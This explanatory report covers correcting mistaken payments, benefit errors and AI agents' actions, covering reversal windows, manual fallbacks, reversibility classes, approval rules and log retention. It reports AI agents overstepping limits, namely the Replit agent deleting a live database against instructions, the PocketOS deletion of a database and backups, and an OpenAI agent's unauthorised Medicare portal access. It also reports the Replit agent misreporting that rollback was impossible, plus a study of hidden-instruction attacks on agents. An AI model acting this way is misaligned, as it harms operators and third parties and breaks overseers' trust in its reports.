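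For the 1,400 older duplicates, the company's bank can request a return for any reason. Nacha's *Risk Management Topic* explains that, since April 2025, the recipient's bank has had to answer within ten banking days, but it can still refuse. That bank has a stronger duty to act if the recipient declines the payment. The wording proposed in Nacha's *Request for Comment* (2026) would generally require it to return the money by the start of the second banking day after the recipient notifies it. Exceptions include cases where the account no longer holds enough money.

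Many suppliers would rather compensate for a duplicate payment by deducting it from the next invoice. This works well if the two companies trade regularly, but it is less useful if the company has paid the supplier only once or if the supplier goes bankrupt before the next invoice.

If the agent had used FedNow, all 2,400 duplicates would depend on the recipients' cooperation or a legal claim.

### Payments made by AI agents

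A payer's rights against their bank depend mainly on whether they authorised the payment and whether the bank carried it out correctly. In the invoice example, the company gave the agent authority to pay, and the bank followed the agent's instructions, so the company probably has no right to a refund, even though nobody wanted the second payment.

Regulation E could lead to a similar result for consumers. It does not treat a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave someone their card or access code and that person misused it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Regulators wrote this exception with people in mind, so it is uncertain how it applies to software. If it does apply, a consumer who lets an agent use their account would bear the losses from its mistakes until they told the bank to block it. A thief hijacking the agent would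 be a different case, because the consumer never gave the thief access.

Businesses have less protection, because Regulation E covers only consumers. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most business transfers in the US, a company may have to honour a payment order that its bank checked through an agreed security procedure. This check normally establishes who sent the order, so an agent with valid credentials will pass it even when it is paying an invoice a second time.

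But Article 4A lets a company and its bank agree on a procedure to detect errors, including duplicates. If the company follows the procedure and the bank does not, the company does not have to pay for a duplicate that the bank would have caught by following it. FedNow does not offer this protection to the banks that use it, because its operating circular excludes error detection from its security procedures. A company that wants such a check would have to arrange it with its own bank.

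Technology companies have begun to standardise how agents prove their authority. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records called mandates. Users can approve a particular shopping basket at the time of purchase or, if they will be absent, sign instructions in advance, such as a maximum price. In a dispute, the merchant and the banks can compare the purchase with what the user signed, but the protocol leaves refunds and liability mostly to existing laws, contracts and card rules.

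OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. Stripe can issue the agent a payment token that works only with one merchant and up to a set amount. The merchant remains the seller and handles refunds, as in an ordinary online purchase.

These limits reduce the damage a faulty agent can do, but they don't necessarily prevent duplicates. If a company authorises its agent to pay any approved invoice up to $5,000 and the agent pays a $3,000 invoice twice, both payments are within the limit. An authorisation that names the invoice and works only once would stop the second payment.

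Payment software also needs to handle missing replies safely. An agent may send a payment, get no reply and send it again, even though the first payment went through. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) sets out a procedure for banks in this situation. The bank waits at least 25 seconds and then asks FedNow for the payment's status. If FedNow has no record of the payment, the bank can resend it with the same message number. Reusing the number protects against a duplicate payment because FedNow checks that message numbers are unique.

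### Caps and holds before a payment is final

A long reversal window would help careless payers but make money less useful to recipients. A shop could not safely hand over goods until the window had closed, because a dishonest customer could take them and then reverse the payment. Employers could also misuse reversals. In 2019, after the payroll company MyPayrollHR collapsed, a payment processor tried to take wages back out of workers' accounts because it had not received the money to cover them.

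CUInsight's *Fed finalizes rule to govern fund transfers over its FedNow Service* reports that the Federal Reserve Board recognised that irrevocable instant payments can make fraud harder to detect and prevent. The same applies to mistakes by software, which can send thousands of payments before anyone checks.

A payer can reduce this risk without weakening finality by checking payments before sending them. In the invoice example, the agent normally sends 200 payments a day, and the fault raises this to 400. If the company's bank stopped the agent at 300, the agent would already have sent between 100 and 150 duplicates, depending on the order of the payments. Someone would then have to investigate on the first day, while every duplicate could still be reversed. FedNow lets participating banks set transaction limits and activity thresholds, and EU banks must let customers set their own limits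 on instant payments.

A cap works less well for a company whose workload varies widely, because it must be high enough for the busiest day. It would also miss a fault that duplicated only five invoices a day.

A hold keeps payments in a queue for a set time before the company sends them. Whether it helps depends on how the company finds its mistakes. If the company holds every payment for two banking days and its own check still discovers the fault at the end of day 12, it can cancel the 400 duplicates in the queue, so only 1,000 need the recipients' consent instead of 1,400. But if it relies on suppliers to report duplicates, the hold delays their payments by two days and presumably delays their reports by the same amount, so the company still needs consent for 1,400.

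Banks have limited powers to delay payments. A bank that receives a FedNow payment can delay giving the money to its customer, generally until midnight on the next business day, if it has reason to believe the customer is not entitled or permitted to receive it. UK banks can delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which an ordinary duplicate payment would not give them.

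Holds can also stop genuine payments. In December 2022, a year after making duplicate payments itself, Santander blocked a couple's payment because the amount was within 58p of another payment. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4268669* treated this as an error and noted that the bank had not contacted the couple. A company can avoid this harm for most invoices by starting the check a few days before the due date, but wages and emergency payments leave less time for a hold.

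## Correcting by hand what the system cannot correct

When software cannot recalculate a past month or pay the arrears, staff can often do so by hand, using a procedure called a manual fallback. They recognise that the software cannot correct the case, confirm that they have the authority to change the decision, and recalculate it under the old rules. After a second person has checked the result, they pay or recover the difference. They then enter the result in the system of record and stop the next automatic run from undoing it.

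### From recognising the problem to recalculating

Staff who don't recognise a software limit may make things worse by entering the correct facts. SSA (2024) describes this happening with people on Supplemental Security Income (SSI) who have also received back pay from Social Security's main programme. If staff enter the adjusted income, the system calculates an overpayment even though SSA owes the person money. Staff have to work out the underpayment by hand and send it as a one-time payment.

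HMRC wrote an unusually detailed procedure for tax credits, which Universal Credit has replaced. Under its *Tax Credits Manual*, staff found out why a claim had dropped out of automatic payment, then looked for a workaround in a log of known errors. They paid by hand only if there was none. According to *TCM0284220*, another page of the guidance, the computer could not fully assess families with 18 or more children or people with no fixed address.

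Next, staff need the authority to change the old decision. Under SSA's *Equivalency and Tolerance Rules* (2008), a correction must satisfy both the time limits for reopening and a tolerance for small errors. Staff generally leave a miscalculation alone unless it changes one person's monthly benefit by at least $1 or the total by at least $2.50, while automated processing corrects differences of ten cents. If staff don't check their authority first, they may make a payment that the agency later has to recover. They may also refuse a correction that the law allows, as DWP did in the Upper Tribunal pension case.

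The recalculation requires the rules and rates that applied at the time. SSA's *Establishing The Correct Minimum Income Level (MIL)* lists dated amounts for manual calculations, going back to January 1974 for some Californian recipients. HMRC staff used a spreadsheet that followed the computer's method, treated each award period separately and deducted everything already paid, so that nobody was paid twice. A spreadsheet like this can correct a payment the computer failed to make, but it repeats any error in the computer's method.

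### Checking and paying Universal Credit arrears

Staff who pay Universal Credit arrears by hand use Local Payments, part of DWP's Central Payment System. DWP's *Approving payments on the Central Payments System* requires a second person to approve every payment, and nobody can approve their own. The approver compares the claimant's details in the two systems, makes sure later readers will understand the notes and checks the payment method.

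The approver is supposed to ensure that the amount is correct but "is not performing quality checks". If a colleague calculated Anna's arrears with the wrong rent, the details in both systems could match and the approver might see nothing wrong. HMRC's manual required a manager to check the case papers, which gave the manager a better chance of finding a calculation mistake.

DWP's guidance on underpayments mostly covers who should receive the money. If a claimant asks for a faster transfer, staff must recall the first payment before issuing another, since otherwise both could arrive. If a couple has separated, each partner gets half of the arrears from their joint claim, and DWP holds a partner's half if it cannot contact them or they have not made a new claim. If only one partner owes a debt, DWP can use all the arrears to reduce it.

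The guidance gives staff no method for recalculating past months, no deadline for paying and no instructions for entering the corrected award in the record. DWP may cover these elsewhere, but someone following this guidance alone could pay Anna the right amount but leave the error in her record.

### Updating the record and stopping the next automatic run

The section on checking postings in HMRC's *Tax Credits Manual* shows how much work updating a record can take. Before doing anything else on a case, staff check that every manual payment appears on the claimant's account in the right tax year. If one is missing, they ask the finance team to add it and check again after ten working days. If it is still missing after three such waits, they treat it as "payment not made" and ask for technical advice. The account may then show less than the claimant received, so HMRC could pay the money again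 after a later calculation. Manual payments due before 6 April 2004 can no longer be traced, so a gap in the record from before that date may be permanent.

Staff also have to stop the software from repeating the original mistake or paying twice. HMRC's *TCM0168040* tells staff to check whether the computer has started paying a claimant before they issue the next manual payment. SSA uses "force pay" procedures for a small number of SSI cases that require an older calculation method its system cannot maintain (SSA (2000)). Staff set the amount by hand, so the software cannot replace it with a wrong one. But that amount can become wrong when rates or circumstances change, so each override needs a review date.

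### What waiting cost in US Social Security

SSA's eight processing centres handle cases that automated programs cannot fully process. SSA OIG's *Reducing Processing Centers' Pending Actions* (2024) examined a random sample of 139 of the 4,224,129 actions pending at the end of September 2022. By August 2023, 102 of the 139 had been pending for at least 300 days and 60 for at least 500. Slow replies from claimants or other SSA offices had not caused the delays.

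The auditors then calculated how much SSA had underpaid or overpaid people at three points in time:

| Point in time | Improper payments in the sample | Estimate for all pending actions |
|---|---|---|
| When SSA first became aware of the problem | $17,186 | $534 million |
| After 12 months | $24,336 | $756 million |
| At the auditors' review | $36,814 | $1,143 million |

The overpayments grew because of the time SSA took to fix problems it already knew about. In one case, SSA learned in June 2021 that it had overpaid a disabled person by about $9,000. It did not act to collect the money until May 2023, when the debt had grown to about $62,000.

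The estimates are imprecise because they depend on very few people. The first amount is based on 17 people, from whom the auditors extrapolated to about 528,000 beneficiaries (90% confidence interval 343,000 to 767,000). The interval for the final amount is $358 million to $1.93 billion. The auditors calculated the two earlier amounts as percentages of the final one. They excluded three unusually large cases, which made up about 80% of the improper payments in the sample, so the true total could be much higher.

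Not all of these amounts are permanent losses, because SSA can still pay arrears and collect or waive overpayments. But cases with improper payments took an average of 698 days to process, almost half of the four years SSA has to reopen a decision for good cause in its main programme.

SSA met its backlog target in four of the six fiscal years from 2018 to 2023, even though the backlog grew from 3.2 million to 4.6 million. Each year it set the target at the level it expected the backlog to reach. In its reply to the audit, SSA blamed years of insufficient funding and said reducing the backlog would require more staff, overtime and better technology.

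### When cases expire in the queue

Suppose 1,000 old cases arrive each month and staff clear 800, starting with no backlog. Each case has six months of its correction window left when it arrives, and staff take the oldest first. After t months the backlog is 200t cases, so a new case will wait

200t / 800 = t/4 months

The wait reaches six months for cases that arrive at the end of month 24, when the backlog is 4,800. From then on, at that staffing level, the agency accepts more cases than it can correct in time. The first case doesn't expire until the end of month 30, so an agency that counted only expired cases would see no problem for two and a half years.

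If staff set expired cases aside, 200 cases expire each month after month 30. If they keep working strictly in order of arrival, every case they reach has already expired, and all 1,000 become permanent errors.

Sorting by expiry date makes no difference here, because the oldest case is always the next to expire. It does help when the windows differ. Suppose half the cases arrive with two months left and half with ten, so the average is still six. If staff set expired cases aside, the results are:

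| Order of work | First cases expire | Cases expired by month 30 | Cases expiring each month after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| By arrival | End of month 10 | 4,000 | 200 |
| By expiry date | End of month 30 | 0 | 200 |

Sorting by expiry date saves 4,000 cases because staff handle the most urgent ones first. But it only delays the losses, because staff still clear 200 fewer cases a month than arrive. The agency has 30 months to increase its capacity or reduce arrivals.

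Under a look-back period, claimants lose money every month they wait in the queue. If 6,000 people are waiting, all their errors have lasted longer than the period, and the average error is £50 a month, they lose a total of £300,000 a month. Assuming all cases take equally long, staff would limit the loss by starting with the largest monthly errors.

SSA has a yearly initiative for old cases, but it covers only cases pending for at least a year. A case with six months left would expire before it qualified.

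### Pausing the clock

An agency can keep delays in its queue from making errors permanent by pausing the time limit while a case waits. The wait then doesn't count toward R in the condition D + R ≤ H.

SSA's *Diligent Pursuit* (1993) allows the agency to revise a decision after the time limit if it reopened the decision and began investigating before the limit. If the agency finishes within six months, the revision can help or hurt the person. If it takes longer, it can still make a revision that helps the person, but it can make one that hurts them only if it shows that it worked as promptly as circumstances allowed.

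Under SSA's *Late completion of timely investigation*, the equivalent regulation for SSI, the investigation can follow a request from the person or start on SSA's own initiative. It consists of gathering facts after SSA has reopened the decision, so a request that nobody has opened may not stop the time limit from running. It would be safer for the law to stop the time limit on the day the request arrives.

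A legal pause does not stop the other limits. While a case waits, the agency may delete the evidence or replace the software that could have recalculated the award, so it has to preserve both. Claimants also still have to wait. In the queue example, after five years a new case would wait 15 months, and the agency would have less reason to hire anyone because cases would no longer expire. A pause therefore works best with a deadline for completing the correction.

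### Correcting many cases at once

If many cases share a cause, the agency can correct them with one program and keep them out of the queue. In the example, suppose half of the new cases come from one mistake in the code. Once a program corrects those, only 500 new cases a month need manual work, and staff who clear 800 can reduce the backlog by 300 a month. A backlog of 6,000 would disappear in 20 months, or in 10 if the program could also correct half of the cases already waiting.

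In January 2025, the US repealed two rules that had reduced Social Security benefits for people with pensions from jobs outside the system, and SSA had to recalculate payments on this scale. The repeal applied to benefits from January 2024, so the recalculation went back more than a year. Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Fairness Act of 2023* (2026) reports that SSA began paying the arrears in late February and had sent over 3.1 million payments worth $17 billion by 7 July. Large automated runs covered about 86% of the people affected. SSA handled the rest manually or in smaller runs, and had warned that complex cases could take up to a year. By contrast, DWP had to review its state pension underpayments largely by hand.

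Bulk correction can miss people who have no record to correct. Many spouses and widowed people never claimed because they would have received nothing under the old rules, and SSA had told some of them so. After the repeal they had to file a claim, which could generally be backdated by only six months. Someone aged 70 who applied in February 2025 could receive benefits from August 2024. If that person had claimed before 2024 and received nothing, SSA could have paid them from January 2024. By late August 2025, SSA had received 164,434 new claims from spouses and widowed people whom the old rules would have affected.

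SSA finished the bulk correction five months ahead of schedule, but an advocate quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Social Security Fast Tracked Fairness Act Payments but at What Cost* (2025) said it did so by moving staff from other work across the agency, which made shortages worse for other beneficiaries. The correcting program can also contain a mistake, so the agency should first compare its results with manual calculations for a sample of cases.

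### Keeping staff able to do the work

Automation handles the easy cases that staff used to learn on. The remaining cases are unusual, and the people who know how to handle them may leave. SSA told its inspector general that 40.4% of the benefits authorizers in its processing centres left in fiscal year 2022, and 29.6% the year after.

Written procedures help, but HMRC's procedure for calculating one manual payment has 49 steps and refers staff to dozens of other pages. An agency could keep its staff in practice by having them recalculate a random sample of ordinary awards by hand each month. This would take some working time, but it would also give the agency another way to find errors in the software.

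### How reliable manual payments are

Some people object that manual payments are slow, inconsistent and open to fraud. SSA OIG's *Accuracy of Critical Payments* (2026) provides evidence for part of this objection. SSA staff issue critical payments by hand when, for example, someone's benefit hasn't arrived and they cannot afford food. One employee enters the payment, another approves it and a processing centre reviews it afterwards. Despite these checks, auditors found errors in 66 of 175 sampled payments from fiscal year 2023, or 38%.

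Most of these errors were in the records. Local offices paid the wrong amount to 17 people, about $5,300 in total, and the later reviews caught this. But reviewers made mistakes when they adjusted the records of 19 people, which led to about $74,000 in improper payments. One case accounted for about $50,000 of that. In another, an employee entered a debt of about $2,700 as $0. Staff also failed to update the payment history of 23 people correctly, so their tax statements were wrong. By September 2025, SSA still had to correct 31 of the 66 payments.

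Better software could prevent some of these mistakes. SSA's systems did not warn staff when an entry conflicted with the payment history or when a person already had a debt on record. Reviewers had to consult more than six complex policies to adjust a record, and some regions had written their own procedures because the national ones were unclear. SSA agreed to add warnings and improve its instructions.

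The risk of fraud is one reason to have a second person approve payments. HMRC had a separate team approve them, and that team could not approve a payment if the record showed that the claimant had died (HMRC's *TCM0240040*). In the SSA sample, staff mishandled six cases in which someone might have redirected a person's benefit to another bank account, but the audit did not measure fraud by staff.

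A manual critical payment normally arrives in five to seven days, but the extra approval can take much longer. In the backlog audit, SSA authorised $6,859 in arrears for one person in November 2022 but did not release the money until February 2023, because a second employee had to approve it. The person would have received the money 111 days sooner if the approval had been immediate. An agency could set a deadline of a few days for approvals and reserve a full recalculation by a second person for large or complicated payments.

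## Undoing the actions of AI agents

An AI agent can change several systems during one task, and each change has its own time limit for correction. The agent acts through tools, which are programs that let it edit a database, issue a refund or send an email. Usually no single command reverses a whole task, so staff or software have to undo each change in the system where it occurred.

### Snapshots, inverse operations and sagas

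A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, such as every row in a database. Software often takes one at a planned point, called a checkpoint, for example before an agent starts work. Rollback replaces the current state with the saved copy. It works even if nobody knows which records the agent damaged, but it also removes everything other people have done since the snapshot. It affects only the system that was copied.

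Rolling back the agent itself can cause a new error. If it is restored to a checkpoint from before it issued a refund, it has no record of the refund and may issue it again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a November preprint, mentions a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects to limit such retries.

An inverse operation reverses a single action, for example by writing an old address back into a customer's record. It doesn't change other people's work, but someone must have saved the old address before the agent overwrote it.

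The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987, handles tasks with several steps. Developers pair each step with a compensating step, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then can't book a car, so it has to cancel the hotel and then the flight. This may not fully restore the earlier position, because the airline might keep a fee.

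### One task after an hour, a month and a year

Suppose Clara Jones tells a shop that she has moved and that her new lamp arrived broken. The shop's agent opens the account of another customer, Dora Jones, by mistake. It replaces Dora's address with Clara's and refunds £80 to Dora's card. It then emails Dora to confirm both changes, revealing Clara's new address.

Assume the shop makes 2,000 other changes to its database each day, takes a snapshot every hour and keeps snapshots for 90 days. A separate log keeps the old values of edited fields for two years.

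| Method | After an hour | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole database | Dora's address returns, but the shop loses about 80 other changes | The shop loses about 60,000 other changes | No snapshot is old enough |
| Write the old address back | Works | Works if nobody has changed the address since | Works if nobody has changed the address since, but parcels may have gone to Clara |
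| Compensate for the refund | The shop may still be able to cancel it | The shop asks Dora to repay £80 | The shop asks Dora to repay £80, or makes a legal claim |
| Compensate for the email | The shop asks Dora to delete it | The same, but Dora may have passed it on | The same, but Dora may have passed it on |

Staff could load the old snapshot into a separate database and copy Dora's address from it, rather than restore the whole database to correct one address. If both the snapshots and the log were gone, they could ask Dora for her address.

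A saga would combine the last three rows of the table. It could correct the record and perhaps recover the money, but Dora would still know Clara's address. The email has a correction window of zero, so nobody can fully undo the task. The shop would have done better to have the agent send the email last, after a short delay in which someone could cancel it. Even a perfect undo would only reverse the agent's mistakes, and the shop would still have to refund Clara.

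### Why older actions are harder to undo

Other actions come to depend on the mistake. Once Dora's record contains Clara's address, the shop may send Dora's parcels there and copy the address to a courier's system. Restoring Dora's old address in her record then corrects only one of several errors.

Later changes can make it unsafe to restore an old value. If people update a typical customer record at random times, once every six months on average, the chance that nobody has changed it t months after an agent's mistake is e^(−t/6). This is 85% after one month and 14% after a year. If the record has changed, restoring the old value without checking could overwrite newer information.

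Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits to small text files. They saved a copy of each file, edited the file as an agent would and, in some tests, added a later edit by another writer. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all eight of those tests. They also tried a procedure that compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's change. It succeeded in all four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file alone so that a person could decide.

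Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems with other tools. In Git, which programmers use to store successive versions of their work, stepping back one version removed a colleague's later version from the main history and kept the agent's. In a database, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted the row, but the database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only those two states would not have detected the loss. They chose these cases to expose possible failures, so the results don't show how often they happen in practice.

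People outside the business may act on an agent's mistakes too. Dora may spend the £80, and the shop would then need her cooperation or a legal claim to get it back, as with other mistaken payments. If an agent publishes a wrong price, customers may place orders that the shop has to honour or cancel.

Meanwhile, backups of the old data expire. Google's handbook says that backups for many of the company's services go back between 30 and 90 days. If errors took six months on average to detect, the figure used earlier, and detection times followed the exponential model, about 61% of errors would still be undetected when a three-month backup expired.

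### Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database from software investor Jason Lemkin's project. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. According to Lemkin, he had told the agent not to change anything, and after the deletion it reported that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

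Lemkin could recover the data because he noticed the deletion quickly and the platform still had a usable earlier state. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up while recovery was still possible. An agent's statement about what can be undone is a prediction, so the operator should check it against the backups.

In April 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company, and its backups. A backup meant to be kept for 90 days offers no protection if an agent can delete it on the first day. Companies can avoid this by keeping at least one copy under separate credentials that the agent can't use, and by making any deletion of backups take effect only after a delay.

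### Reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose labelling each tool before an agent uses it, according to how well someone could undo its effects. The examples in this table come from their registry of tools:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Read rows from a database | Act |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Save a new version in Git | Act, then notify the user |
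| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Create a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover, for example because a person must help | Close a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Change rows in a database | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Restoring an earlier state exactly has three requirements. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The person or agent responsible must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The log entry with Dora's old address meets the first requirement, but the second is not met if the agent can read the log and has lost permission to edit customer records. The third is no longer met for the email once Dora receives it.

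If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. The class can also depend on the call's arguments, so a tool may have a lower class for a narrowly defined harmless use. Calls the system does not recognise count as R4. An operator can move a tool to R1 by having the software save the existing state before each call. If saving fails, the original class applies.

A registry entry can also declare an undo window, and an operator who relies on saved copies has to state how long they are kept. The window matters because an action's class can change over time. If the only backup of a file lasts 30 days, deleting the file is R1 on the first day and R4 on the 31st. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when saved copies expire. A label such as "R1 for 30 days" would let an operator compare the window with the time it usually takes to find a mistake.

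The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. It labels 333 of the tools R0 and 115 of the other 203 irreversible. MCP's own hints can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example, but they don't specify how to undo an action or how long that remains possible.

These numbers are based on draft labels that the researchers wrote and checked with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67 of the others. His review was not independent, because he is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. His ratings differed most from the registry on the label that matters most for undo. Of the 31 tools labeled exactly restorable in the registry, he gave only one the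 same label.

Part of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about whether an outsider might notice a change. The same tool can also have different effects in different settings. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a simple text box, reopening the tab recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. The classes are useful for asking about recovery, but an operator would have to test the answers on its own systems.

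### Compensation after a failure or within a time window

RAC, the system that Perera and colleagues built, records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the problem seems temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate for the completed actions in reverse order. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, or RAC can use a language model to determine this.

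In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the researchers made the third booking fail. The agent then had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent and one with extra instructions about recovery each failed all three attempts. An agent with RAC succeeded in two of three. In a repeat of the test with a stronger model, every method failed, including RAC. Three attempts are too few to show how reliable any of the methods is.

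RAC is designed for failures that become visible during the task. If the email tool broke down after the refund, RAC would help the shop recover. But in Dora's case every tool worked, so no error message triggered a recovery. Users can add their own checks for actions that run without error but do the wrong thing, but those checks would have to detect that the agent had opened the wrong account.

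If RAC finds no compensating tool for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of printing text on a screen, which needs no "unprint" command. But this default is dangerous for an email, which also has no compensating tool but does have an effect. The reversibility classes instead treat an unknown action as irreversible, which is safer but leads to more requests for approval. RAC also compensates for everything the agent did, even when only part of the task needs reversing.

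*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system that takes time and later dependencies into account. An agent can only propose changes, and a separate program checks them against fixed rules before they take effect. To reverse a change, the system uses an exact inverse if one exists. Otherwise, it can compensate for the change if the required conditions can still be restored within a "validity window". If they can't, it blocks the reversal or passes the case to a person. The system checks these options again at the time of the reversal, so an action that software could compensate for in January may need a person in June.

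Mnemosyne also rejects any compensation that would cancel something later records depend on. For example, if Dora's parcel is already on its way to the wrong address, the shop would have to deal with the parcel before reversing the address change. In tests of seven dependency problems, the system rejected all five unsafe compensations and accepted both safe ones. It logs each correction as a new entry and keeps the old one, which avoids the problem advisers described with overwritten Universal Credit statements.

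The time limits are the least tested part of the design. Chang and Geng did not evaluate how the system handles timeouts or failed actions in outside services, and their reusable deadline policy exists only as a specification. The system can also enforce only the rules its developers have written, so if they leave out the rule that parcels depend on addresses, it will not protect the parcels.

Few other designs address recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 127 with updating it and 66 with forgetting it. Only 27 offer any form of rollback, the rarest of the capabilities examined. The paper describes its collection as a map of the field and not a complete count.

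Their 27 works cover three different things called rollback: restoring the agent's stored information, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing effects in the outside world. Ding and colleagues think undoing outside effects is rarer still. In the shop's case, restoring stored information could remove a false note about Dora from the agent's memory, but only undoing the outside effects could recover the £80.

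### Rolling back a model and repairing its decisions

When a company discovers that a new version of its model makes mistakes, it can often return to the previous version within minutes, but the decisions the new version has already made remain in force.

Suppose an agent decides 500 refund requests a day. A new version wrongly refuses 4% of them, and staff notice after 90 days. By then the agent has made 45,000 decisions and wrongly refused 1,800 refunds. Rolling back the model prevents another 20 wrong refusals a day, but the customers already refused won't get their money until someone finds their cases and pays them.

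To narrow the search, the company can run the old model on the saved requests and compare its answers with the new version's decisions. If the two disagree in 6% of cases, staff have to review 2,700 requests instead of 45,000. This would miss any mistake that both versions make. Some disagreements would also be due to chance, because language models can give different answers to the same request. The old model's answer is therefore a reason to check a case, but it doesn't prove which decision was right.

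To make this comparison, the company needs to know which version made each decision and what information it used. Ding and colleagues propose linking every action to the stored records that justified it. If one of those records later turns out to be false, staff can find the decisions that relied on it without reviewing every decision.

If the faulty version wrongly recorded in the agent's memory that a customer often makes false claims, the restored version may read that note and refuse her next request too. The company therefore has to correct the model, its memory and its past decisions separately. Restoring all of the agent's memory from before the update would remove the false note, but also 90 days of correct ones.

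### Approval before irreversible actions

If nobody can undo an action, a person can check it beforehand, but agents take many actions that someone might want to check. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing simulated office and customer service tasks. They counted how often each rule would have interrupted the model in 1,209 ordinary runs. They also looked at 29 attacks in which hidden instructions had misled the model and they could identify a harmful action.

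| Rule | Requests for approval in ordinary runs | Harmful actions stopped for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Use reversibility classes and track possible data leaks | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The last rule performed best against the attacks, but its whole advantage over the second came from treating visits to web pages as a way to leak data. It also didn't reduce the burden on users. It would have asked users about 1.6 times per run, and of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. The recordings can't show whether users would have made the right choice when asked.

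A company whose agents complete 1,000 such tasks a day would receive nearly 1,600 requests. Answering them at 30 seconds each would take about 13 hours. People who approve that many requests will probably start approving them by habit.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, q the chance that the approver notices, L the loss that nobody could reverse afterwards, and c the cost of one check. Approval pays for itself if

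p × q × L > c

If one email in 1,000 is wrong, the approver catches half of those and each check costs 15p, requiring approval is worthwhile when a wrong email does more than £300 of permanent damage. That might be true of an email containing medical information but not of an ordinary receipt. People are likely to catch a smaller share of errors when they have more requests to answer, so asking them to approve harmless actions makes the important checks less effective.

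What the approver sees also affects q. A request to "email Dora Jones about her refund" looks normal. If it also showed that the complaint came from Clara's email address, the approver could spot the mistake. One request for the whole task would make this easier than three separate requests for the address, the refund and the email.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that gives users this kind of overview. It shows what the agent should change, what it must leave alone and what the applications currently contain. It also marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and before a rollback it warns users about effects it cannot automatically compensate for. In a study with 37 people, participants felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more than they did with a chat interface. Both interfaces replayed the same agent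 actions, so the added trust did not come from better results, and it could be harmful if the labels were wrong.

Companies can avoid many approval requests by making actions reversible for a while. An email can wait ten minutes before it goes out, and a deleted file can stay in a hidden folder for 60 days. As with held payments, a delay helps only if someone or something is likely to find the mistake in time. Agents then need approval mainly for actions that can't wait and whose effects nobody could reverse or adequately compensate for.

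## How far back logs and monitoring must reach

Someone can undo an AI agent's mistake only after learning of it, and by then the records that would explain it may no longer exist. The safety gap is the span in which an error can still do harm, or someone can still challenge it, but the logs, model version or monitoring data needed to find and explain it are gone. If C is the time after a decision during which it can still do harm or face a challenge, and K is how long the evidence survives, then

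safety gap = max(0, C − K)

If a claimant has 13 months to challenge a decision and the agency deletes its logs after six, then for the last seven months the claimant can still dispute the decision, but the agency may be unable to explain it. When an investigation needs several kinds of evidence, K is the shortest of their retention periods.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending for a test gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent viewed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The incident is useful here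 because government documents later established many of the dates. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
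| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the incident | 97 |

OpenAI's own detection lag was therefore at most 54 days. It may have been slightly shorter, since The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports only that the company learnt of the access in August. Unlike OpenAI, Services Australia could secure the portal, but its detection lag was 84 days. The agency had not noticed the access on its own, and Cyprus Mail reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

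OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

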